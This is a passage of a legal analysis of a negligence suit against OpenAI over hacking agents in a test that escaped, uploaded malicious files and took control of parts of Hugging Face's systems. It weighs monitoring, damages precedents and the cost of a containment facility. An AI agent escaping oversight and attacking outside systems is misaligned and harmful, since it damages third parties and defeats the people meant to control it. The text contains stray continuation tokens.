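The best untaken precaution for a plaintiff to cite would be closer monitoring. LASST also faults OpenAI for not leaving the cyber guardrails on, but that would have made the test much less informative, and measuring a model's hacking ability is itself a safety measure. Monitoring has no such drawback. The attack lasted long enough for somebody to stop it, and Bonta's allegation about earlier warning signs, if true, suggests that a working monitor would have caught the escape sooner. OpenAI could reply that better monitoring would only have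 shortened the intrusion, so it should owe only the cost added by the delay in stopping it.

Damage would be harder to prove. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's highest court rejected a claim for interfering with a company's computers because the unwanted emails had cost employees time but had not damaged or impaired the computers. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the same court denied negligence damages to businesses that lost income when a gas leak drove residents away, because the leak had not harmed the businesses' own property. Hugging Face has a better case than the plaintiffs in either suit because LASST alleges that the agents uploaded malicious files and gained control over key parts of the company's systems, which is closer to property damage. Hugging Face also found weaknesses in its own software, so a jury might assign it part of the fault and reduce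 the award.

If the case reached the question of breach, the danger to other companies' computers would probably be enough to establish it. Monitoring a test of hacking agents costs little compared with a break-in. A break-in is also the harm that makes a lack of monitoring careless, so Section 29 would give OpenAI no defense. If Hugging Face added testimony about human extinction, it would risk a fight over prejudice and invite the argument that catastrophe was the real reason for the safeguard.

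The unrealized catastrophe would matter if OpenAI proved that monitoring would have failed and that only a separate facility, like the $40 million one in the earlier example, would have held the agents. Even then, ordinary losses might justify the facility if escapes were frequent enough. Suppose 80 losses of control in one year cost outsiders an average of $500,000 each, an invented figure. The ordinary loss would be $40 million, so the facility would break even without counting any catastrophe. If only the 27 publicly reported incidents had cost anyone that much, the total would be $13.5 million, and Hugging Face would need to count the catastrophe to prove breach.

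The danger to strangers could also support punitive damages. But if the attack cost Hugging Face $2 million, punitive damages of nine times that amount would be $18 million, less than half the price of the facility. OpenAI would have to expect two or three such verdicts a year for the punitive awards alone to make the facility worth buying.
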